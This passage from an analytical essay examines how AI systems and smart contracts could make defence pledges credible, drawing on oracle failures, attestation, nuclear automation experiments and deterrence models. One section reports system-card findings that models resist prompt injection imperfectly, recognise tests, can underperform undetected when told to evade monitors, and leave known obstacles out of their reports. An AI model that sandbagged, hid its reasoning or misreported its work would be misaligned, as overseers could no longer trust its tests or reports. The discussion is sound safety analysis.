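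Threats that depend on other people's contracts are mostly theoretical for now. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, an Ethereum research forum post explaining these results, notes that contracts on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, can hardly inspect one another. This seems to favour the defender, whose contract only has to respond to an attack, while a challenger's contract has to detect the pledge before it can carry out a threat against it.

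### Mutual pledges as reaction functions

Several parties that want to defend one another could use the contracts studied by Gudmundsson and Hougaard (revised January 2026), which are simpler than programs that read each other's code. Each player submits a *reaction function*, which states what that player will do for every combination of the others' actions. The outcome must be a fixed point, where each player takes the action it promised in response to what the others do. With two players and two actions each, each player has only four reaction functions to choose from.

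With two players, these contracts can sustain roughly what the folk theorem allows programs to sustain. With four or more players, or three with at least three actions each, they can sustain every outcome, however bad. The proof assumes that players rank having no fixed point below everything else, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard call its construction highly artificial. Still, it means that four allies have an equilibrium in which nobody helps anyone as well as one in which they defend one another, so the existence of the second is no evidence that they will do so.

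They narrow the choice by asking for *safe* reaction functions, which never leave a player with less than it could have guaranteed itself. The defence pledge is not safe, because the defender would do better by staying out. A payment from the protégé would fix this. Suppose the protégé puts 0.16 into the contract, which passes it to the defender if the defender helps. The defender then ends a fight with 0.01 and needs no deposit. The protégé's payoff from a defended fight falls from 0.8 to 0.64. That is less than the 0.7 it holds in peace, so it has no reason to provoke a fight even though help is certain. This result is only arithmetic on the running example. The payment also means that the defender gains slightly from war, and that a challenger able to grab what it wants could take another 0.06 before the protégé found it worth fighting.

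For mutual pledges of money, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each member promise to match the lowest contribution among the others if a joint defence is only as strong as its weakest part. If contributions add up, they recommend matching the others' average, rounded down. Suppose four firms can each put up to 3 units into a defence fund, and every unit in the fund is worth half a unit to each firm. If all give 3, each gains 3. If one gives nothing while the others give 3 unconditionally, it gains 4.5. Under the matching rule, the others would cut their contributions to 2, then 1, then 0, and that firm would gain nothing. If they rounded up instead, a firm could give 2 while the others still gave 3, and it would gain 3.5 rather than 3.

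The rule that stops freeloaders also helps a challenger. A challenger that paid one firm slightly more than 3 units to contribute nothing would empty the fund of all 12. If the other firms had promised unconditionally, the same bribe would remove only 3. A defence fund therefore probably needs a minimum that members pay whatever the others do.

### When the oracle is wrong

People already bet large sums on contracts that depend on reports of war. Polymarket, a betting site, settles many of its markets through an oracle called UMA. According to Fortune (2024), someone proposes an outcome, anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond, and holders of the UMA token vote on any dispute.

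In November 2025, people bet on whether Russia would capture a certain intersection in the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The outcome was decided by a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Somebody made an unauthorised edit to the map that showed a Russian advance, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared. More than $1.3 million had been traded, and some winners reportedly made returns of up to 33,000 per cent, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* infers a motive from the timing, which is suggestive but not proof.

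The data site Struct reproduces the rules of a sister market with a later deadline. Those rules counted the intersection as captured if the map shaded any part of it red, even if control was later lost. A defence contract with such a trigger could have sent the defender to war over a map edit that lasted less than a day. The Institute for the Study of War has since begun to mark the map while edits are under way and to announce when they are final. A contract could wait for the final version, but the protégé would have to hold out until then.

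A vote among token holders has also failed. In March 2025, a Polymarket market had about $7 million at stake on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal. It settled on "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). Citing a journalist's social media post, ForkLog (2025) reports that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes. This was less than a majority, so other voters must also have supported the result.

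Bettors may also pressure the oracle's sources. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers pressed Fabian to change his Times of Israel report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground on 10 March. More than $14 million depended on whether Iran had struck Israel that day, and the rules excluded intercepted missiles. The strangers asked him to write that the missile had been intercepted. One offered his colleague a share of the winnings, and another threatened Fabian's life. He refused to change the report and went to the police.

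In the running example, both the challenger and the defender would gain from a false report that no attack had happened. The challenger could pay up to 0.2 for it and still do as well as it would in peace. Once the attack had begun, the defender could pay up to 0.15, since the report would let it stay out and keep its deposit. An oracle must therefore stand to lose more than the combined 0.35 by lying, or have some other reason to be honest.

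### Side deals, changeable terms and small deposits

The challenger can leave the oracle alone and compensate the defender for losing its deposit. If the deposit is 0.2, the challenger can deploy a second contract that pays the defender 0.06 if the first contract takes the deposit. Staying out then costs the defender 0.14 and fighting costs 0.15, so it stays out, and the challenger keeps 0.44. The deposit has to be at least 0.35 to make every such offer unprofitable. Banning side contracts would be difficult. Hubáček and Yeo note that people can disguise extortion contracts as ordinary financial ones, so a court would have to establish their purpose. The same is presumably true of bribes.

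A deployed contract's code may let an administrator or a vote change its terms, so Gudmundsson and Hougaard's claim that nobody can change a deployed contract needs qualification. A defender with that power could reduce its deposit to nothing just before an attack. If token holders vote on the terms, others can pressure the voters. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) models how the people who supply an automated exchange with funds could use a contract to pressure those who set its fees. The simplest protection is to fix the terms until the pledge expires, or to require enough notice for the protégé to find another defender, as the 1954 treaty did.

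The deposit also has to match the defender's loss in the worst case, because resisting a severe attack is likely to bring the largest losses. A defender that expected to lose 0.15 and deposited 0.2 will stay out if it would lose 0.4 by fighting. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when payoffs are occasionally extreme, and mention incidents in which somebody exploited this weakness for $20 million. A storage firm can probably lock up enough money to cover its worst week, but it is hard to imagine a state locking up roughly what it would lose in a war.

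## Checking that the AI system will do what the pledge says

Few defenders can afford a deposit that covers their worst case, so others have to judge whether the AI system would carry out the pledge anyway. In the storage example, an outsider would have to establish five things:

1. The program that the storage firm has published is the one running on its machines.
2. That program would cut off a firm that seized a neighbour's processors.
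3. Nobody will replace or retrain it while the pledge is in force.
4. The storage firm cannot override it, or would lose too much by doing so.
5. The program is able to lock a thief out, and the lockout would hurt.

If any of these five points is false, the protégé may have to fight alone. Suppose the challenger is equally confident of each point, given that the earlier ones hold. Its estimate of q is then that confidence raised to the fifth power. In the running example, a q of 0.4 deters the challenger, and reaching that value requires about 83 per cent confidence in each point. At 80 per cent, q is 0.33 and the challenger attacks.

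The difficulty of checking depends on the kind of system. A *scripted module* is a short, fixed program that locks out a thief when the oracle reports a seizure. A *general agent* is a large neural network that runs much of the storage business and would decide how to respond to a seizure the same way it decides everything else.

### Which program is running

Attestation is the usual way to show which program a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, and changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint. An outsider sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the number and the fingerprint, signed with its key. The random number shows that the chip signed the reply after receiving the request. The outsider then checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint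 matches that of the published program.

The answer covers one program on one machine. The storage firm could be running a second program that reopens the accounts the first one closes. The firm also keeps the machine in its own building, where it can try to extract the key, which would let it sign anything. The challenger also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer has close ties to the defender.

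Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a harder version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. An adversary would have to know that the American systems it has seen are harmless and that there are no others. Ruling out secret data centres might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware inside the United States. A defence pledge is easier to check because it needs only one working system, and the only other things to check are those that could block it. For the storage firm, these are the programs and people with administrator access to the storage.

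Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The firm first publishes a value that fixes the network's weights (the numbers set by training) without revealing them. After each run, it can prove that the output came from those weights and a stated input, and anyone can check the proof quickly. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the run itself. If it took 10,000 times as much (an invented figure), the proof would take ten seconds for a scripted module that runs in a thousandth of a second, and about a week for a general agent that thinks for a minute. The product that tempted the challenger may have shipped by then.

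A proof is also available only after the program has run, and it cannot force the firm to run the program or act on the result. However, a contract could take the firm's deposit unless the firm supplied a valid proof by a deadline. The oracle would still have to confirm the lockout.

### Why reading the weights is not reading the policy

Publishing a neural network in full would not show what it would do. The code that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, but the network's behaviour depends on billions of weights. The defender's policy is the rule that assigns a response to every possible situation. In the waiting program, that rule takes up a few lines. Nobody knows how to find the equivalent rule in the weights of a large network.

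An inspector can run the network on any one situation and see the result, but there are too many situations to test them all. If 100 yes-or-no facts could affect the decision, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years. A scripted module that uses only three such facts has eight cases, so an inspector can test every one.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how future AI systems might make binding commitments to one another, and compares checking those commitments to reading brains. People have far more neurons than salamanders, but nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, let alone what it will want in an hour. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly don't understand how they produce its behaviour.

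Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. Some analyse a finished network, while others build one to be understandable from the start, for instance out of separate modules. Leskelä doubts that a capable agent's modules would be separate enough, because the agent could use a trustworthy module for an underhanded purpose. She also points out that being able to explain an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to predict them in a particular negotiation, especially if the agent is more capable than the inspector or is trying to mislead. For example, an inspector might find the part of the storage agent that recognises a seizure and show that recognising one usually leads to a lockout, but would still have to rule out an exception for thieves who are important customers.

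Leskelä has similar doubts about mutual transparency between AI systems. Developers have made progress mostly by training larger networks, not by building the elegant, readable systems that early writers on AI safety often assumed. She suggests that people might even be better than AI systems at showing one another that they are honest, because they evolved together and had to cooperate. Later AI systems might redesign themselves to be readable so that others would make more deals with them, in which case they would be good at making commitments even though the first powerful systems were bad at it. But before an agent became readable, it could set up something outside itself, such as a program that undoes its pledge, and an inspector who read only the agent would miss it.

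### What tests show about current models

Nobody can read a general agent's policy, so the main evidence is how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties in tests before release.

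A challenger could also try to persuade the defender's agent not to respond, for example by hiding a message in the agent's files saying that the seizure was authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent. If the attempts were independent, a challenger would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. They are probably not independent, but a challenger can practise on its own copy of the model and use the attack that works best. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

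One reason to be cautious about test results is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Suppose the challenger puts the chance that the storage agent would respond to a real seizure at 0.3, then watches it respond to ten staged ones. A bluffing agent responds only when it recognises a test. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, it would pass all ten about a third of the time, so the challenger should raise its estimate to 0.55, which is enough to deter the challenger from attacking. If the agent has a 99% chance of recognising each test, the estimate rises only to 0.32 and the challenger attacks.

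The trend is unfavourable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes the similar results to mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. A challenger with access to it might hope to learn whether the storage agent meant to keep its word. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and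 it sometimes escaped detection when they asked for certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without writing anything down, and controlling what it does write. Models that predict text better are also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes improve it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both abilities are imperfect measures, but the study concludes that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

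Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times and so allows more reasoning before any text appears. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

Outsiders also have to consider who runs the tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that many of the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment of that model came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. The same problem would arise if a defender had its agent tested by a model from the same family, and the challenger would have more reason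 to distrust the results than most readers of a system card do.

### Changes, overrides and the means to act

A test result applies only to the version tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including how often it took risky actions on its own initiative. But it was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. This matters for a pledge because the operator may be the one who wants to break it.

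Patell and Guest add that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Outsiders therefore need evidence that nobody has altered the model since the test. Attestation can reveal that the fingerprint has changed, but not whether the change was a security fix or the removal of the pledge. The storage firm could leave a scripted module untouched for a year, but a general agent would soon fall behind its competitors without updates.

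AI systems also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider, as one solution, a system that refuses to help with any successor lacking the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult, and dangerous because people need to be able to correct an AI system that has the wrong goals. If nobody could remove the pledge from a general agent, it would be hard to keep that agent under control. Putting the pledge in a separate module, which each new agent inherits but cannot edit, would avoid most of this problem.

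The obedience that developers test for doesn't protect against an override, because an agent that reliably stays within its principal's instructions will stand down when its principal tells it to. Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, the locks that states put on nuclear weapons, as evidence that a weapon can have a credible lock. These locks stop an individual from launching a weapon without authorisation, but they don't restrict the military as a whole. Similarly, a password that only the storage firm's directors know would stop an employee from switching off the module, but not the directors. To bind the directors, the firm would have to give part of the password to somebody else, such as the protégé.

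A general agent may also depend on the company that runs its underlying model. OpenAI now checks for misaligned behaviour in all outside use of Astra that involves tools. This monitoring might flag an agent as out of control if it suddenly locked another firm out of its files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment as ways to manage its models. These are sensible precautions, but they give a third company the power to stop the defence.

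The means to intervene are easier to test. A model can pretend to be less capable than it is, but a drill in which the module really locks an account is hard to fake. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a drill, because models can leave out obstacles they know about when reporting their work. According to findings that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's November models were more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra. A successful drill can also become out of date, since the challenger may later copy its files elsewhere and no longer mind losing access.

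### Leaving the inspection to somebody else

A trusted inspector could examine the storage firm's program and machines and publish only a verdict, which would keep the firm's secrets safe. A competent engineer could inspect a scripted module, but the inspector of a general agent might have to be another AI system.

Leskelä considers a central arbitrator, a system with much more computing power than the agents whose promises it checks. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly sure that none of the others had secretly biased it. It would only verify intentions, not punish anyone, so agents that disagreed about laws might still accept it. Either the agents or humans in AI laboratories could set one up.

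Her main objection is that the arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents, and the deals it made possible might not be worth the resources. More computing power might not be enough, as the salamander example suggests, so the arbitrator would have to judge agents partly by their history and by small inconsistencies in their behaviour. She allows that it might need these resources only temporarily if agents made most of their valuable commitments early.

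A less demanding option is a network of trust. Suppose agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together. A and C can then make agreements through B, although they cannot read each other. Leskelä thinks this would extend existing trust, but she doubts that the sketch can be turned into a practical system, because the available links would depend on which agents happened to exist. Confidence also falls quickly as chains get longer. If each link is 90 per cent reliable, a challenger's confidence in a promise that passes through nine links is 0.39, which is slightly too low to deter the challenger.

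All these methods require someone to take part in the checking, and the challenger may refuse. Leskelä observes that the target of a threat has little reason to go through a burdensome process just to learn that the threat is real. A defence pledge is a promise to the protégé but a threat to the challenger, so the protégé will gladly inspect it, while the challenger might prefer to remain ignorant or appear so. The evidence should therefore be easy to check and hard to avoid, which again favours a simple module. Leskelä also notes that simple mechanisms suit threats better than they suit complicated trade agreements.

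### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

Patell and Guest study restraint, whereas a defence pledge is a promise to act. A good defence pledge also promises restraint, because the challenger must believe that the defender will leave it alone if it doesn't harm the third party. This becomes harder to believe as the defender gains power. For example, a storage firm that comes to hold everyone's files could use its lockout to extort its customers.

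They describe two difficulties. In a *power shift*, the party that made the promise becomes so much stronger that a penalty that matters today becomes trivial. A $40,000 deposit, for example, would matter little to the storage firm if it grew to a hundred times its size. In a *type shift*, that party's aims change because new people take over or power changes the people already there. This could happen if the storage firm changed owners.

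Their formal model has two states. State A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a penalty m that it will pay if it later uses its advantage against B. B then decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. If B waits, an aggressive A can gain V by exploiting its advantage. In the basic version, a promise of restraint keeps the peace only if m is at least V. Both types of A then make the promise and keep it, so B can wait without ever learning which type it faces.

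In this model, a state cannot prove that it is restrained by spending money in advance, the way the storage firm with more at stake proved its resolve. An aggressive state gains the most from being left alone, so it will pay whatever a restrained state would pay and attack later.

They suggest putting assets in escrow instead, but an aggressive state could wait until it got them back, or use its new power to seize them. One answer is to keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that their owner never needs to take them home. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke its promise. A storage firm could also place its most valuable machines in a building that somebody else controls.

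Another proposal is the *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. This is close to a defence pledge built into a machine. Patell and Guest explain that to trust it, adversaries would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the weapon and that its owner was not building ordinary weapons to replace it. Such shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal. The owner would be tempted to trick the shield into detecting a false attack, and the enemy would be tempted to hide a real one from it. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction, such as a ban on entering a certain area, would be easier to trust because the weapon would only have to determine its own location. The storage module's task is comparably simple if the cluster's records reliably show whose jobs are running on whose processors.

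None of this is ready for states to use. Patell and Guest call the technology for verifying such claims relatively nascent, and cite an estimate that chips able to enforce flexible limits might take "several years" to develop. They are more hopeful about adversaries that are unsure whether the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage or would abuse it, because those adversaries need only enough reassurance not to attack.

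### Point by point against the pledges of states

*Reputation* is an uncertain guide to what a state will do, since its leaders and their aims change. A scripted module with an unchanged fingerprint is still the same program, so if it has locked out thieves in twenty small disputes, the main doubt about the next one is whether its owner will interfere. A general agent's record is weaker evidence, because its developer may have replaced the model since. Leskelä also warns that an agent with long-term aims would be honest while the stakes were low, whatever it intended to do when they were high. States can do this too, but an agent can more easily start again under a new name.

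*Domestic audiences* give states less of an advantage than they seem to. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Voters might be less forgiving if the leader abandoned an ally. A lockout costs the storage firm $20,000 more than doing nothing, so its shareholders would probably be pleased if it broke the pledge. Patell and Guest propose that American law should require the president to consult Congress before using force, so that breaking a promise of restraint would meet public opposition. The firm could similarly require several other firms to consent publicly before anyone switched off the module. This would give it an audience it otherwise lacks, and would work equally well for a general agent if the other firms could tell when somebody had altered the agent.

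*Stationed troops* show an ally that the defender is willing to keep paying. In an example Patell and Guest take from the political scientist Kai Quek, a state builds a nuclear base abroad and then has to maintain it. Troops also make an attack on the protégé an attack on the defender. Software is a poor substitute for troops, because a firm that loses a copy of its agent can restore another in minutes. But the storage firm could run its own jobs on the protégé's processors. If a seizure would make the firm lose jobs worth more than the $20,000 it saves by doing nothing, the firm would rather respond, even without a deposit. This works with any kind of AI system, and the challenger can understand it without reading any code.

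A court can order a storage firm to pay for breaking a contract, but no court can make a great power fight for its ally. A court can also order the firm to restore access to a customer it locked out under its pledge, so the parties should settle beforehand whether the lockout is legal. A state that entrusted its defence pledge to an AI system would gain much less credibility than a firm would, because the state could change its own laws and would probably keep the power to switch the system off. The case that AI pledges are more credible than states' pledges is therefore strongest for scripted modules in disputes between firms under the same courts. However, those firms also need a defender least, because the victim of a seizure can sue.

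## Deciding how automatic the response should be

A scripted module that nobody can override will carry out the pledge, but it will also lock out an innocent firm if the cluster's records wrongly show a seizure. Letting the storage firm's directors stop the module would allow them to prevent that mistake, but it would also weaken the pledge, because they could break it after a real seizure to save money.

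### What a person can add after the alarm

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to fire.

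Perimeter addressed a different problem from the storage firm's. It was there in case Soviet leaders could no longer retaliate after a nuclear attack, which they would presumably have wanted to do. The defender of a third party can act but may not want to. Handing the decision to another person helps only if that person worries less about the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz think delegation to junior officers makes nuclear threats more believable partly for this reason.

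People have also caught false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was a computer error and did not pass it on to his superiors, who might otherwise have ordered retaliation.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, human confirmation failed to stop an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border from shooting down a British Tornado that was returning to base. Both of the aircraft's crew were killed. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and had received no reply to the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

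The Patriot's crew had little information beyond the machine's own classification. A person in that position adds a delay but hardly any new evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, which might lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe the alarm. A storage engineer would be better placed than the Patriot's crew if they could telephone the two firms, but not if they saw only a message saying "seizure confirmed".

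### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the claim that automation makes threats more credible. Their British respondents read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, during which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO action.

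They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 citizens each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 more citizens did the same. This second run left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
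|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Greater | No significant difference | Slightly greater |
| Fear of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports a difference in support of only 0.18 on the full seven-point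 scale. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

The earlier version also included a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under human control raised the MPs' estimate by 3.6 points, and automating the explicit threat added only about 0.6. Stating the threat clearly seems to have increased its credibility with these MPs more than automating it did.

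These experiments tested an aggressor's nuclear threat, not a defence pledge. Russia was the challenger, Estonia the protégé, and Britain one of the defenders. The results therefore show most directly how a challenger might use automation to keep a defender out. Automation might add less to a defence pledge, because carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed alliance is close to suicidal, which leaves more doubt for automation to remove. If automating a pledge did add 12.3 points, a challenger that had thought the defender 30 per cent likely to come would now think it 42.3 per cent likely, just above the 40 per cent needed for deterrence in the running example. The smaller gain found among MPs would not be enough to reach that threshold.

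Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of accidents may help an aggressor, because its target might give in to avoid a disaster. The same fear is a drawback for a defender, since a challenger that expects to be falsely accused is harder to deter.

Every respondent read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. In the automated version, this included confirmation that the launch system was on. A real challenger may have no such confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states would be reluctant to share the source code of a nuclear launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and would have a reason to bluff about having such a system. A storage firm could publish its module with less risk.

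### Automating the signal instead of the response

A defender can also automate how it shows its resolve and decide later whether to fight. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose this for a defender that doesn't yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. Before it finds out, it binds itself to a public rule that sets which costly action it will take if it turns out to be resolute and which if it does not. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender can still fight or back down.

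The binding rule lets a defender signal its resolve for less than the sunk costs described earlier, which had to be too high for an irresolute defender to copy. An irresolute defender cannot copy this signal however much it spends, so the smallest visible expense is enough.

One of Sawada and colleagues' numerical examples shows the difference. The good is worth 3 to a resolute defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one. Each has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, and fighting lowers its payoff by 1.5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 on average to the resolute defender, which will fight, and −1.02 to the irresolute one, which won't unless something binds it. Two thirds of challengers would stay away from a defender that was certain to fight, while the rest want the good enough to attack anyway.

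An irresolute defender mistaken for a resolute one would keep the good two thirds of the time, which is worth 0.53. A resolute defender without a rule must therefore spend 0.53 to show that it is resolute, while one with a rule spends 0.1, the smallest amount available in the example.

The defender could instead commit itself through a penalty for backing down. A penalty above 1.02 would make even an irresolute defender fight. If the largest possible penalty were 0.6, an irresolute defender would sometimes bluff, and challengers would sometimes test a defender that turned out to be resolute. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for this example, assuming an even chance that the defender is resolute.

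| Method | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war | Chance that the challenger takes the good without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty above 1.02 for backing down | 1.15 | 33% | 0% |
| Signalling rule fixed in advance | 1.00 | 17% | 50% |
| Signal chosen freely at the time | 0.78 | 17% | 50% |
| Penalty limited to 0.6 | 0.73 | 29% | 45% |

Tying hands is best for the defender if the defender can create a large enough penalty, but in this example it also doubles the chance of war compared with the signalling rule. Sawada and colleagues prove that the defender does better under the signalling rule than by tying its hands whenever the available penalties can neither make an irresolute defender fight nor stop it from bluffing. They consider this the more realistic case for states, because there is little evidence that leaders can create large enough penalties. The storage firm could create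 one with a deposit.

The last column matters more for a defence pledge than in the model, where the defender owns the disputed good. If the good belongs to a protégé, a defender that honestly signals low resolve shows the challenger exactly when the protégé is unprotected. The protégé would much prefer a defender with tied hands, even though tied hands lead to more wars. This is an inference from the model, which has no third party.

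The signal can also be reversed. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, it saves money by spending only when it is irresolute, so that doing nothing signals resolve. A storage firm that usually cared about its neighbour would then publish a costly notice only in the weeks when it did not care. This seems risky for an automated system, because a crashed module would look the same as a resolute defender.

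Sawada and colleagues suggest that a state could create such a rule by law or with an algorithm. They compare it with DEFCON, the American military readiness scale, which links threat levels to planned actions that are costly and visible. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviets would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An automatic signal sent in error wastes a little money or misleads the challenger, which is less serious than the fight that a mistaken automatic defence would start. The rule still has to be binding, but Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if the defender can alter the plan or interfere with the algorithm.

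### How often a false trigger would occur

Suppose the storage module wrongly detects a seizure on 0.1 per cent of days. The chance of at least one false trigger in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. If each false trigger costs the innocent firm $200,000 and the storage firm $30,000, the two firms together lose an average of about $84,000 a year.

A second, independent check that lets through only 1 per cent of false alarms would cut the daily rate to 0.001 per cent, the yearly chance to about 0.4 per cent, and the average damage to about $840. If each check catches 99 per cent of real attacks, the two together catch 98 per cent. The challenger in the running example is deterred if it expects intervention at least 40 per cent of the time, so the drop from 99 to 98 per cent hardly matters.

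This benefit shrinks if the checks are not independent. Suppose that one false alarm in five comes from a faulty record that both checks read. The second check then lets through all of those alarms and 1 per cent of the rest, about 21 per cent in total, and the yearly chance of a false trigger is about 7 per cent. If the checks always make the same mistakes, the yearly chance is 31 per cent again. A protégé that wants to fake an attack will look for a record that both checks rely on.

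Shared errors can also come from the people who supply the data. The earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper describes VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selected information that tended to confirm their fears. The biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. A second program using the same information would probably have given similar results.

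Using three independent checks, and triggering the defence when any two detect an attack, works better still. If each check gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days and catches 99 per cent of attacks, the yearly chance of a false trigger is about 0.1 per cent and the system catches 99.97 per cent of attacks. Making the checks independent is again the difficult part. The storage firm might use the cluster's scheduler, the electricity meters on the processors and a report from the firm that owns the building as its three checks.

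The more seizures the pledge deters, the larger the share of its responses that will be mistakes, because the likelihood that an alarm is real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the checks. If a seizure occurs once in ten years, about 21 per cent of the alarms from a single check are real, compared with 96 per cent of those confirmed by the second, independent check. If the pledge deters so well that a seizure occurs only once in a hundred years, the figures fall to about 3 and 73 per cent.

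### Leaving room to correct a mistake

Better checks reduce errors, and the design of the response can limit the damage from those that remain. Little published work compares response designs for AI pledges, so the comparison below is an inference from the storage example and the running example.

| Design | Credibility lost | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated response | Little, if the later steps are also automatic | The costliest part of any false alarm that ends early |
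| Delay | Little if a seizure pays off slowly, most of it if it pays off at once | False alarms that someone can clear in time |
| Human confirmation | Depends on how often the person would refuse to act on a real attack | False alarms that the person can recognise from other evidence |
| Expiry of the response | Little, if the response renews itself while the attack continues | Lasting damage, but not the initial harm |
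| Cancellation by joint consent | Almost none, unless the challenger can coerce the protégé | False alarms that the protégé is willing to call off |

*Delay* only slightly weakens the storage firm's credibility. The thief gains $50,000 from a week with the extra processors, so a day's wait lets it gain about $7,000 before the lockout starts. If the two firms can clear up 90 per cent of false alarms within that day, the yearly chance of a false trigger falls from 31 per cent to under 4 per cent, even without a second check. Delay would fail against a challenger that could copy the protégé's data in an hour. It also gives a thief time to move its files elsewhere, after which the lockout would no longer hurt it.

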